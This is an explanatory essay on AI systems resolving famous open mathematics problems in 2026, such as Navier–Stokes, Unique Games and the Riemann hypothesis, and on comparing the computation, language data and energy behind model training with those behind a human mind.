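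Lean doesn't check whether the statement it has verified is the one mathematicians cared about, so people still have to compare the two. Lean's kernel can also have bugs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1. But by November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, while several without one had turned out to be flawed.

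### A demand for new insights

In early 2025 the absence of such results was a respectable argument against language models. The researcher Cole Wyeth pointed out that they had memorised more than any person could, yet had never proved a theorem that anyone cared about or contributed a new insight to any science. Demski and Wyeth (2025), in *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?*, asked readers for counterexamples. Demski's own candidate was a rumour that a model had suggested a working fix to a chemist stuck on a synthesis, and that the chemist couldn't find the idea anywhere online.

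Wyeth's demand was a fair test because it specified in advance what would count, and it was met in little more than a year. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and considered it innovative because it used ideas from a distant area of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

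Some sceptics moved on to other tests. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. He complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss each new achievement and name another that would really impress them.

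It is fair to criticize anyone who changes the test without explaining what was wrong with the old one. But people sometimes discover that a test was poor when a machine passes it, as many did with chess. To find out whether open problems are also a poor test, we need to look at how the systems solved them.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. They treat a fluid as continuous matter rather than as molecules, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether it could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to even out the motion, so it was far from clear that a singularity could form.

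OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's staff heard a rumour on 1 September 2026 that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, running many copies as agents in groups. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, staff told some groups to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

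Staff also gave the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and proved that solutions can develop a singularity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged the groups of agents to try different approaches, and after a while used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest. Partway through, they switched to a better-trained version of the model that had become available.

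A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out long and thin. The vortex spins faster and faster as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). That is more than the prize, but the computation was still small compared with training. The 100-billion-parameter network from the earlier example would have used 2.6 × 10²² FLOP to write 130 billion tokens, less than half a percent of its training compute.

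People supplied much of the mathematics. In a 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to build singularities by hand while most of the field used computer simulations. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, stack infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, to produce a singularity. The prize problem requires the force acting on the fluid to be smooth, but theirs, though smooth in every layer, could become rough when they combined the layers. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's system relied heavily on their work and overcame this last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

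The rumour that started OpenAI's effort turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent most of a year on related problems, using models from both companies, and had solved a version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying he got no answer. OpenAI has since said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. The company thinks anonymised data from their sessions is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule it out.

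Even in the worst case, the model couldn't have copied a finished proof from those drafts, because Buckmaster and Alpöge didn't have one for the full problem, but it could have picked up ideas. The answer to an open problem can't be in the training data, but most of the ideas needed to find it may be, just as they are in the literature a human mathematician reads.

### Unique Games and the Riemann hypothesis

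The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about a kind of colouring puzzle. Each rule links two objects, and for every colour of one it allows exactly one colour of the other. For example, a rule might require B to be green if A is red, blue if A is green, and red if A is blue.

You can easily find out whether a colouring can satisfy every rule. You colour A red and follow the rules from object to object. If you reach a contradiction, you start again with A green, then blue. This method fails if even 1% of the rules have to be broken, because you don't know which ones to ignore. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles in which some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from puzzles in which none satisfies more than 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can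 check quickly.

The conjecture matters because it would limit many practical algorithms. Suppose you want to split the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If Khot was right, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

OpenAI published its Unique Games proof on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, described it as one of 372 results that the company released that day and said it came with a Lean proof. The method was very different from the one used for Navier–Stokes. A single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the 372, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*,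 each result took an average of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product that anyone can subscribe to. These figures describe the whole batch, and the Unique Games proof may have taken much more computation.

Human experts had heard that the proof was coming. On 11 September, Dor Minzer, a leading specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to get messages about a rumoured proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own.

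The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for years. She first thought that someone on psychedelics might have written the paper, which was full of irrelevant citations and impossible for her to read without help from AI. But she also found something new in it. Proofs in this area typically rely on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that it can be tested by reading only a few symbols. The model used none of the few standard codes. It invented what she called a "completely new bizarre code" and "alien craziness", built by some recursive method.

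The Riemann hypothesis was resolved the following month. It concerns how closely the number of primes follows a simple estimate, which treats each number x as having a chance of about 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances for every number up to a million predicts about 78,627 primes, 129 more than the actual 78,498. According to the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million.

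Alpöge announced on 20 November that Anthropic's models had proved a more general version, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. An earlier AI proof had established a weaker limit on the error. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to work out the ideas for themselves. A commenter on his post suggested that a person might have proved the hypothesis some months before, in about 2% of the pages. Even if that is true, the models still had to find their own proof, unless the human one was in their training data.

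### How much do the failures matter?

We hear about the problems that AI systems solve much more often than the ones they don't. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 research problems. If each of the 372 results came from a different problem, the model solved or made substantial progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted. The share it fully solved was lower.

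The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in total, about 170 billion of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. They solved none of the other Millennium problems at the time, although staff had moved agents off those problems before they could work on them for long.

Even with these failures, one success is enough to show that a system can solve a problem of this kind, because the success can't be luck. A student who guesses on 4,000 multiple-choice questions will get many right, but nobody produces a valid proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by guessing, however many attempts they make, since almost every string of symbols fails the check. The failures show how reliably the system can solve such problems, which matters a great deal for planning a research programme.

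A 9% success rate seems a weak reason to doubt the model's intelligence. Mathematicians generally don't publish their failed attempts, and a person who made progress on 372 open problems, spending a few hours on each, would be among the most productive mathematicians in history.

To measure reliability, testers have to choose the problems before anyone knows which ones a model will solve. Epoch AI did this with its fixed list of 68 problems. First Proof, a test that Nature reported on in June, also used problems chosen in advance. They were research-level questions that were absent from the training data, and mathematicians graded every answer.

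### Problems that come with a checker

A famous conjecture has an exact statement, and everyone agrees on what would settle it. These features make it a convenient test, but they also suit current AI unusually well. Developers train models on problems with checkable answers, and an agent working on a proof can test its steps as it goes.

Many intellectual achievements had no such checker when people made them. Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth moves round the Sun, which implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody measured this shift until 1838. In an interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this kind of delay under the heading "The verification loop on conceptual breakthroughs can be a century long". A system that excels with quick feedback may be much worse at judging which of several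 untested theories deserves decades of work.

Most of what we call judgement, whether in science, politics or raising children, involves questions of this second kind. Solving open problems is weak evidence of how well an agent handles them. But it is some evidence, because an agent can't check its work at every step, and with thousands of possible approaches to a proof, it needs some sense of which are promising.

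### Persistence and breadth

One might also suspect that the systems succeed through stamina and wide reading, without much depth. This is partly plausible for Navier–Stokes. Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours each, a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years of full-time work. They also had a promising human method to build on. If a university had had 440 capable mathematicians all spend a year extending the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, it might have got the same result.

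The October results are harder to explain this way, because many mathematicians have spent far longer than three hours on a single open problem without success. Breadth of knowledge may explain more. A model trained on papers in every field can apply a technique from one field to solve a problem in another, as happened with Erdős's unit distance problem. Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to find out how many of the 372 proofs contain important new ideas and how many are "mostly mash-ups of existing techniques".

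If Moshkovitz's description is right, the Unique Games proof isn't a combination of existing techniques. She texted this first reaction on the night of the release, but she knew those techniques as well as almost anyone.

People have also made some of their best discoveries by trying a great many ideas. Patel begins an interview with Terence Tao by discussing the astronomer Johannes Kepler, under the heading "Kepler was a high temperature LLM". (A higher temperature setting makes a language model's output more random.) Kepler once believed that the five regular solids, which include the cube, determined the spacing of the planets. He tested one idea after another against Tycho Brahe's observations until he found that the planets move in ellipses. We don't usually call this brute force, because Kepler's guesses were good and he recognised the right answer when he reached it.

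The search for elliptic curves of high rank better illustrates persistence without much depth. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in fractions or whole numbers. For example, x = 3 and y = 5 is a solution, since 27 − 2 = 25. A standard procedure can generate all the solutions from a few starting ones. The rank is roughly the number of independent starting solutions that each generate infinitely many others. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32.

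Quanta Magazine headlined its November report "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". The searchers used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody has settled the deeper question of whether ranks can grow forever. People share this limit. Elkies also held the previous records, and the record had risen by just one in the 18 years before 2024.

### Is mathematics more than proof?

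On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They argued that the real goal is understanding, and that solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

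Solving an open problem used to be a good proxy for understanding. A person who proved a famous conjecture nearly always understood why it was true and could explain it to others, and the proof often introduced ideas that people could use elsewhere. AI has weakened this connection. When Aaronson wrote about the October results, people still appeared to understand almost none of the proofs. Buckmaster called the first model-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

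This is a strong argument about what mathematicians should value, but it doesn't settle the question of intelligence. People may be unable to follow a proof because it is badly written, because the model didn't understand it, or because the idea is unfamiliar to them. Bad writing is a real gap in capability, since explaining things well is a skill, but it doesn't show that the model lacked understanding, because many human mathematicians have also been terrible writers.

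The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Mathematics is more than proof* that current AI still lacks some of the abilities that mathematicians use besides proving theorems. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and invent the concepts that make an answer possible. People posed all three problems described above. Khot's conjecture shaped a field for two decades while it was still unproved. Bernhard Riemann gave up on proving his own hypothesis after "some fleeting vain attempts" because he didn't need it for what he was working on. This hasn't hurt his reputation, so we don't measure mathematical intelligence by proofs alone.

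In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) answers Ord by pointing out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without whatever abilities it lacks. This is a good reply to anyone who expected the hardest problems to require those abilities, and a reason not to use their absence to predict what AI can't do next. But it doesn't show that the abilities are unimportant, or that AI has them. If a machine can settle a great conjecture without being able to pose one, then settling conjectures is a worse test of overall mathematical ability than most people had assumed.

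### Proofs and paid work

The same problem appears on a larger scale outside mathematics. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture and video animation. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would find each result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

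Willison notes that an early version of Astra solved the ten long-open problems that OpenAI announced in August. In September, Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours. Yet it fails at nearly four out of five paid jobs that ordinary freelancers complete.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so when someone proves a famous theorem, we can reasonably guess that they could also learn to edit a video or plan a kitchen. Nobody has shown that an AI system's abilities go together in this way, although we make the same guess about AI almost without noticing. Solving an open problem is excellent evidence that a system can reason about mathematics at the highest level, but we would have to test separately for the other things an intelligent person can do.

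Patel remarks that a model capable of such proofs still can't be his video editor. This may be partly because editing has no equivalent of Lean. Whether a cut improves an interview depends on the taste of the host and the audience, and it may take weeks to find out. In their interview, Patel and Sanderson discuss why real-world tasks don't fit the environments in which developers train models. A human editor also improves over months of corrections, which a model can keep only as notes.

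Patel doesn't expect this gap to last. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, or more. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on the freelance projects in thirteen months gives that forecast some support from outside mathematics. But those projects also have a clear brief and a finished product to judge, unlike much of an editor's job.

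## How do the resources used to train AI compare with those behind a human mind?

A freelance video editor needs a childhood and a few years of practice to reach a professional standard. People who are unimpressed by AI's results often say that training AI took far more than that. The claim is hard to check as it stands, because it doesn't separate computation, words and energy, and because people disagree about what to count for the human.

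### Computation

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so researchers can't count a brain's FLOPs directly. They instead estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do everything a brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the best-known attempt, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the research funder Open Philanthropy.

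One of Carlsmith's four methods estimates how many signals cross the brain's synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries a signal on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross them every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith argued that the brain's other signalling processes wouldn't add much, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, given the right software.

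Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. A person's brain has therefore done the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30, with a plausible range of 10²² to 10²⁶.

The New York Times gave a figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *What Are Data Centers Doing?* (October 2026). A rough calculation gives a similar total. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that 100,000 of its processors trained the model, according to PC Gamer. If each processor averaged 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 100 days, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The speed and duration are assumptions, but they are realistic for current hardware, and only a large error would change the result by a factor of ten.

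On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The disclosure accompanied Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which the company's chief science officer also published data on how well its models predict text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation Claude takes to train, and that some models used well below 10²⁶ FLOP.

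The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), but it covers only "most" models. In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more without contradicting the statement. Claude Fable 5 found the Jacobian counterexample, so we can't assume that this result came from a model below the limit.

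| Brain's speed, in FLOP per second | Total over 30 years | GPT-6 Astra, at 10²⁷ | A Claude model at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 100,000 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10 times as much | the same |

On the central estimate, both companies used far more computation than a person does. At the top of Carlsmith's range, though, a 30-year-old has used as much as a Claude model at the limit, and more than the models below it. Carlsmith also gave a chance of up to 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, a person would use 10³⁰ FLOP by the age of 30, a thousand times GPT-6 Astra's total.

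The two sides of the table also cover slightly different things. The brain's total includes all 30 years, whether the person was studying, doing chores or asleep. People learn as they act, so there is no obvious way to subtract the part that wasn't training. A model's FLOP count, by contrast, usually leaves out failed runs, small experiments and the earlier models that helped produce its training data.

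### Words

The gap in language is much better documented. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads an average of 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 200 million words. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a gap Patel calls "close to a million fold difference".

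A ratio of a million is the top of the range, and reaching it takes 200 trillion training tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the 200 million words a child hears, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much. Even at the lowest of these ratios, no plausible correction to the child's word count would close the gap.

Patel sees the same pattern outside language. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience of how objects move, that is a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but robots trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work by themselves.

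An obvious objection to comparing a model with one person is that no person knows as much as the model. A teenager who has heard 200 million words can't discuss tax law, Portuguese poetry and organic chemistry the way a frontier model can. To compare their sample efficiency, we would have to know how many tokens a model needs to become as capable as an ordinary adult. Nobody knows, partly because models acquire skills in such a different order from people.

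Patel also anticipates the objection that a child is born with a head start, while a model begins with random numbers. If that explained the gap, pre-training should shrink it, and Patel argues that it doesn't shrink enough. AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts to write example answers and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have, whereas an educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. During reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do a textbook exercise once or twice.

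Some of Patel's readers thought this was still the wrong comparison. One of them, replying to crescit_eundo's post *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), wrote that human learning should be compared with what a trained model does with material in its prompt. Given a description of a programming language it has never seen, a model can often start using the language after one or a few examples. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts the number but objects that it is "measuring the wrong loop". On this view, the slow, expensive loop builds the model, and a person's learning should be compared with the fast loop, in which the finished model picks up something new.

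This is a good reply, within limits, and an experiment on people also supports it. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) asked people to play a simple video game in which ladders looked like ladders and monsters looked like monsters, and most finished in under two minutes. When the team disguised the objects so that nobody could guess what each one did, people took more than 20 minutes. Much of our speed at learning new things comes from what we already know, and the same is true of a model.

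A model can keep what it learns from its prompt only by saving notes, while a person who learns a programming language this week will still be improving at it next year. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on expert examples, which they wouldn't do if prompts were an adequate substitute for training.

#### Could a bigger network close the gap?

The human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts the largest current models at about 5 trillion parameters. Larger networks learn more from each token, so perhaps people need less data than models simply because their brains are bigger networks.

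Patel tests this with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to several hundred training runs in 2022:

log-perplexity = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A bigger network reduces the second term and more data reduces the third.

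When engineers split a fixed amount of compute optimally between network size and data, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without increasing the total error. Because the exponent on D is only 0.28, that growth corresponds to using 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data.

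So even an infinitely large network would need more than a tenth as much text, and the gap with people is at least 50,000-fold. Patel concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". That seems right if the formula holds at such extremes, but the formula describes only one way of training, in which the network usually sees each piece of text once. It doesn't show how well a method designed for scarce data could do.

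#### Models on a child's ration

Alex Warstadt and colleagues set up the BabyLM Challenge in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. A harder version allows only 10 million.

The first year's winner, from the University of Oslo, did surprisingly well on grammar. One test measures how often a model gives the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair a higher probability. The winner got about 85% right, compared with 84% for Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Llama 2 did clearly better on tests of understanding, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

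The Oslo team reached that score partly by running the same text through the network hundreds of times. After the 2024 competition, the organisers reported a strong relationship between how much computation entrants used and how well their models did. Developers can therefore use more computation to get somewhat better results from the same amount of text, although they had little reason to while new text was cheap.

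In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a small network from scratch on video from a camera that a boy wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video amounted to 61 hours, about 1% of his waking life in that period. The network learned to match what he saw with what people said to him. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the correct picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

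These experiments suggest that ordinary neural networks can learn grammar and the names of common objects from about as much data as a child gets. Many linguists expected them to learn less. No network trained on that amount of data has come close to being able to write software or prove theorems, both of which people learn to do.

#### Why Patel thinks it matters

Patel thinks AI can be useful despite the gap. Accountants do many of the same tasks as other accountants, and software engineers do many of the same tasks as other software engineers, so a company can train a model on those tasks at enormous expense and spread the cost over billions of uses. The gap matters for work that keeps producing problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel thinks software engineering is partly like this, and was willing to bet in June that demand for human engineers would be higher in 2028 than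 now.

Free, downloadable models trail the best private ones by only about four months. In the essay, Patel takes this as a sign that recent progress has come mainly from data, since a rival can copy a model's data by collecting its answers but can't copy its secret training methods. According to IT之家, however, McCandlish credits much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Both could be right, because a better algorithm may save computation without learning any more from each example.

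### Energy

In February 2026, Sam Altman complained at an event in India that people who criticise the energy used to train AI forget how much it takes to train a human. He said a person needs about 20 years of food before becoming smart, not counting the billions of earlier people who worked out how to survive and do science. Altman thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses to answer it, and that AI had probably caught up by that measure.

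Sridhar Vembu, the co-founder of the software company Zoho, objected to equating technology with a human being. Parents don't feed a child in order to produce a problem-solver, so it is reasonable to object to treating a child's upbringing as a use of resources. But comparing the resources is still worthwhile, since Altman presented the comparison as a defence.

A person who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts, or 17.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. The brain alone uses 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over the same period. If each of GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 processors drew 2 kilowatts for 100 days, including its share of the cooling, together they would use 480,000 megawatt-hours, about as much energy as 27,000 people use from birth to the age of 20.

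Food is a small part of the energy it takes to raise someone in a rich country. If we include heating, transport, schools and everything else, an average American accounts for roughly 9 kilowatts, or nearly 1,600 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Training the model would then have used as much energy as raising about 300 Americans. A full comparison would also add the energy used to make the chips and build the data centre. Altman's point about food is true, but the totals don't support the suggestion that training a model and raising a person take similar amounts of energy.

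Altman's case is stronger for answering questions. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that a single chatbot query takes less energy than a microwave oven uses in 10 seconds. For a 1,000-watt oven, that is 10,000 joules, enough to run a human brain for a little over eight minutes. If a question would take a person longer than that, a typical chatbot reply uses less energy than the person's brain would. This comparison doesn't extend to efforts as large as the one on Navier–Stokes.

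### Should evolution count?

The comparisons so far have counted the human side from birth. But a newborn's brain is the product of evolution, a very long process of trial and error that many people think is the real counterpart of pre-training. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed the equivalent of about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a hundred trillion times as much as GPT-6 Astra's training.

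Cotra wanted to know how much computation it might take to find intelligence by repeating evolution, so it made sense to count every animal, including those that left no descendants. Counting only one line of ancestors gives a far smaller total. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. If every ancestor had had a modern human brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the line would add up to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, and even that is an overestimate, because for most of that time our ancestors had tiny brains or none. Counting the whole population instead of a single line therefore raises the total by a factor of more than a billion. A similar choice is whether to include developers' failed experiments when counting the computation used to train a model.

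Patel rejects the comparison with pre-training for another reason. He puts the human genome at about 3 gigabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have passed on a brain's worth of trained connections. It more likely found good settings for the learning process, such as what a baby pays attention to and finds rewarding, and left the connections to form during life.

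This is a strong argument about data, but evolution still counts toward the computation behind a human mind. A search can take an enormous amount of computation and produce a very short answer. Evolution may have used 10⁴¹ FLOP to produce less than a gigabyte of useful instructions. How much that head start helps a child is a separate question, and the size of the genome sets only an upper limit.

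AI also depends on human evolution, because humans designed the networks and wrote most of the text used to train them. If we count the evolution of the human brain toward a child's total, we should count it toward a language model's as well. Both totals then become about 10⁴¹, and the difference between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ is negligible.

Culture works the same way. Students learn calculus in a year because other people spent centuries developing it. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and if each had used 10²⁴ FLOP, humanity would have used 10³⁵. Children and language models both learn from the results, but a model is trained on a much larger share of them. Altman counted culture only on the human side, which makes AI's training look small only because it leaves out what AI learned from the same people.

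### Do sight and touch count as data?

Children don't learn language from words alone. They can see and touch a dog while someone says "dog". In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that when vision is counted, a young child has taken in more data than a large language model. He assumed that 2 million nerve fibres from the eyes each carry 10 bytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of text at two bytes each.

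LeCun's rate was probably too high. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006) measured the signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, an eighth of what he assumed for each eye. At that rate, one eye would still deliver nearly 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes in 18 years. That equals about 240 trillion tokens of text, so a young adult has received at least as much raw data as most of the largest models were trained on.

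Patel converts sensory input into tokens and estimates that a person receives only tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, at least a thousand times less. The difference comes from how much of the signal one treats as repetition. Someone who looks at a wall for an hour receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing. Text is far more concentrated because a person has already decided what was worth writing down.

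Patel has a better argument than the token count, which is that people blind from birth miss most of this sensory data and are just as intelligent as everyone else. The volume of visual data therefore can't be what makes people intelligent. Blind children still touch things, move around and hear what happens, and those experiences may be essential. But they carry far less data than vision, so it is hard to believe that human learning depends on taking in as much data as a model does.

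### One training run, many copies

A company can train a model once and run millions of copies. Divided among a million copies, 10²⁷ FLOP of training is 10²¹ FLOP each, less than even the lowest estimate for a person. On the central estimate, each copy's share of GPT-6 Astra's training computation is less than a human brain's once there are more than 1,000 copies, and OpenAI used 10,000 on Navier–Stokes alone. The energy comparison also reverses, since 480,000 megawatt-hours shared among a million copies is about half a megawatt-hour each, less than the energy in the food a person eats in a year.

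Dividing the resources used in training by the number of copies makes sense for a company comparing the cost of a model with the cost of employing people. All the copies share one round of training, while each new person has to learn to read from the beginning. The division makes less sense as a measure of how well a model learns, because a lecture takes the same preparation whether one person downloads it or a thousand do. The copies also start with identical knowledge, so a million of them aren't like a million people who have each learned something different.

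Dividing the number of words in the training text by the number of copies of a model makes no sense. The whole text helped set every copy's parameters, just as each pupil in a class of 30 hears the whole lesson.

### Which conclusions survive?

One training run for GPT-6 Astra, or for many Claude models, probably took more computation than one human life. But this depends on how much computation we estimate the brain does, and it could be false for the most efficient models. We can be more confident that training took more energy, because energy use can be measured without estimating how much computation a synapse does. This is still true if we count all the energy used to support a child's American lifestyle, but not if we divide the training energy among thousands of copies of the model.

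The claim about words holds under all of these choices. Evolution and the senses add no words to a child's total, and people and models both learn from text that others wrote. No one has yet trained a model with the abilities of today's best systems on only as much language as a person receives. People can therefore learn difficult things from far less language than any current AI system can, although this alone doesn't settle whether "intelligence" means learning from less.

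## Should intelligence mean learning efficiently?

If two chess masters play equally well, most people would guess that the one who learned faster is brighter. People who hold the efficiency view judge machines the same way.

François Chollet, who designed the coloured-grid puzzles that Mitchell's group adapted, made the best-known case for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He holds that intelligence is the rate at which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. On this account, skill is a product of intelligence, but a system's skill doesn't prove that the system itself is intelligent.

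### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet's argument starts from the fact that developers can give a program a skill without making it better at learning. One way is to build the knowledge in. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ question and writes it into a program, the intelligence was the engineer's. The program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" on which someone writes a proof.

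The other way is to add training data. A program could store every video-game situation it has encountered, along with a good move for each. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the move. It could generalise only to near-matches, however much data it had. But with unlimited practice games, almost every situation would have a near-match, so the program could reach any level of skill.

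In 2019 Chollet thought deep learning worked much like this. His example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

The comparison with stored situations doesn't fit current models well. Mondorf and colleagues found general ideas inside them, and a near-match to an existing proof wouldn't have settled the Unique Games Conjecture. Chollet accepted that deep learning might generalise better than he thought. His main point holds either way, because high skill at a task the developers knew about in advance doesn't show whether the system learns well or had a lot of practice.

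### Chollet's formula

The full formula is long, but its core is a fraction:

intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- Skill is the level the learner reaches on the task, such as 90% of answers correct.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave out. If the test only repeats the examples, the difficulty is zero, so memorising them earns nothing.
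- Priors are the parts of the solution that the learner had before it started.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the learner, that it receives while learning.

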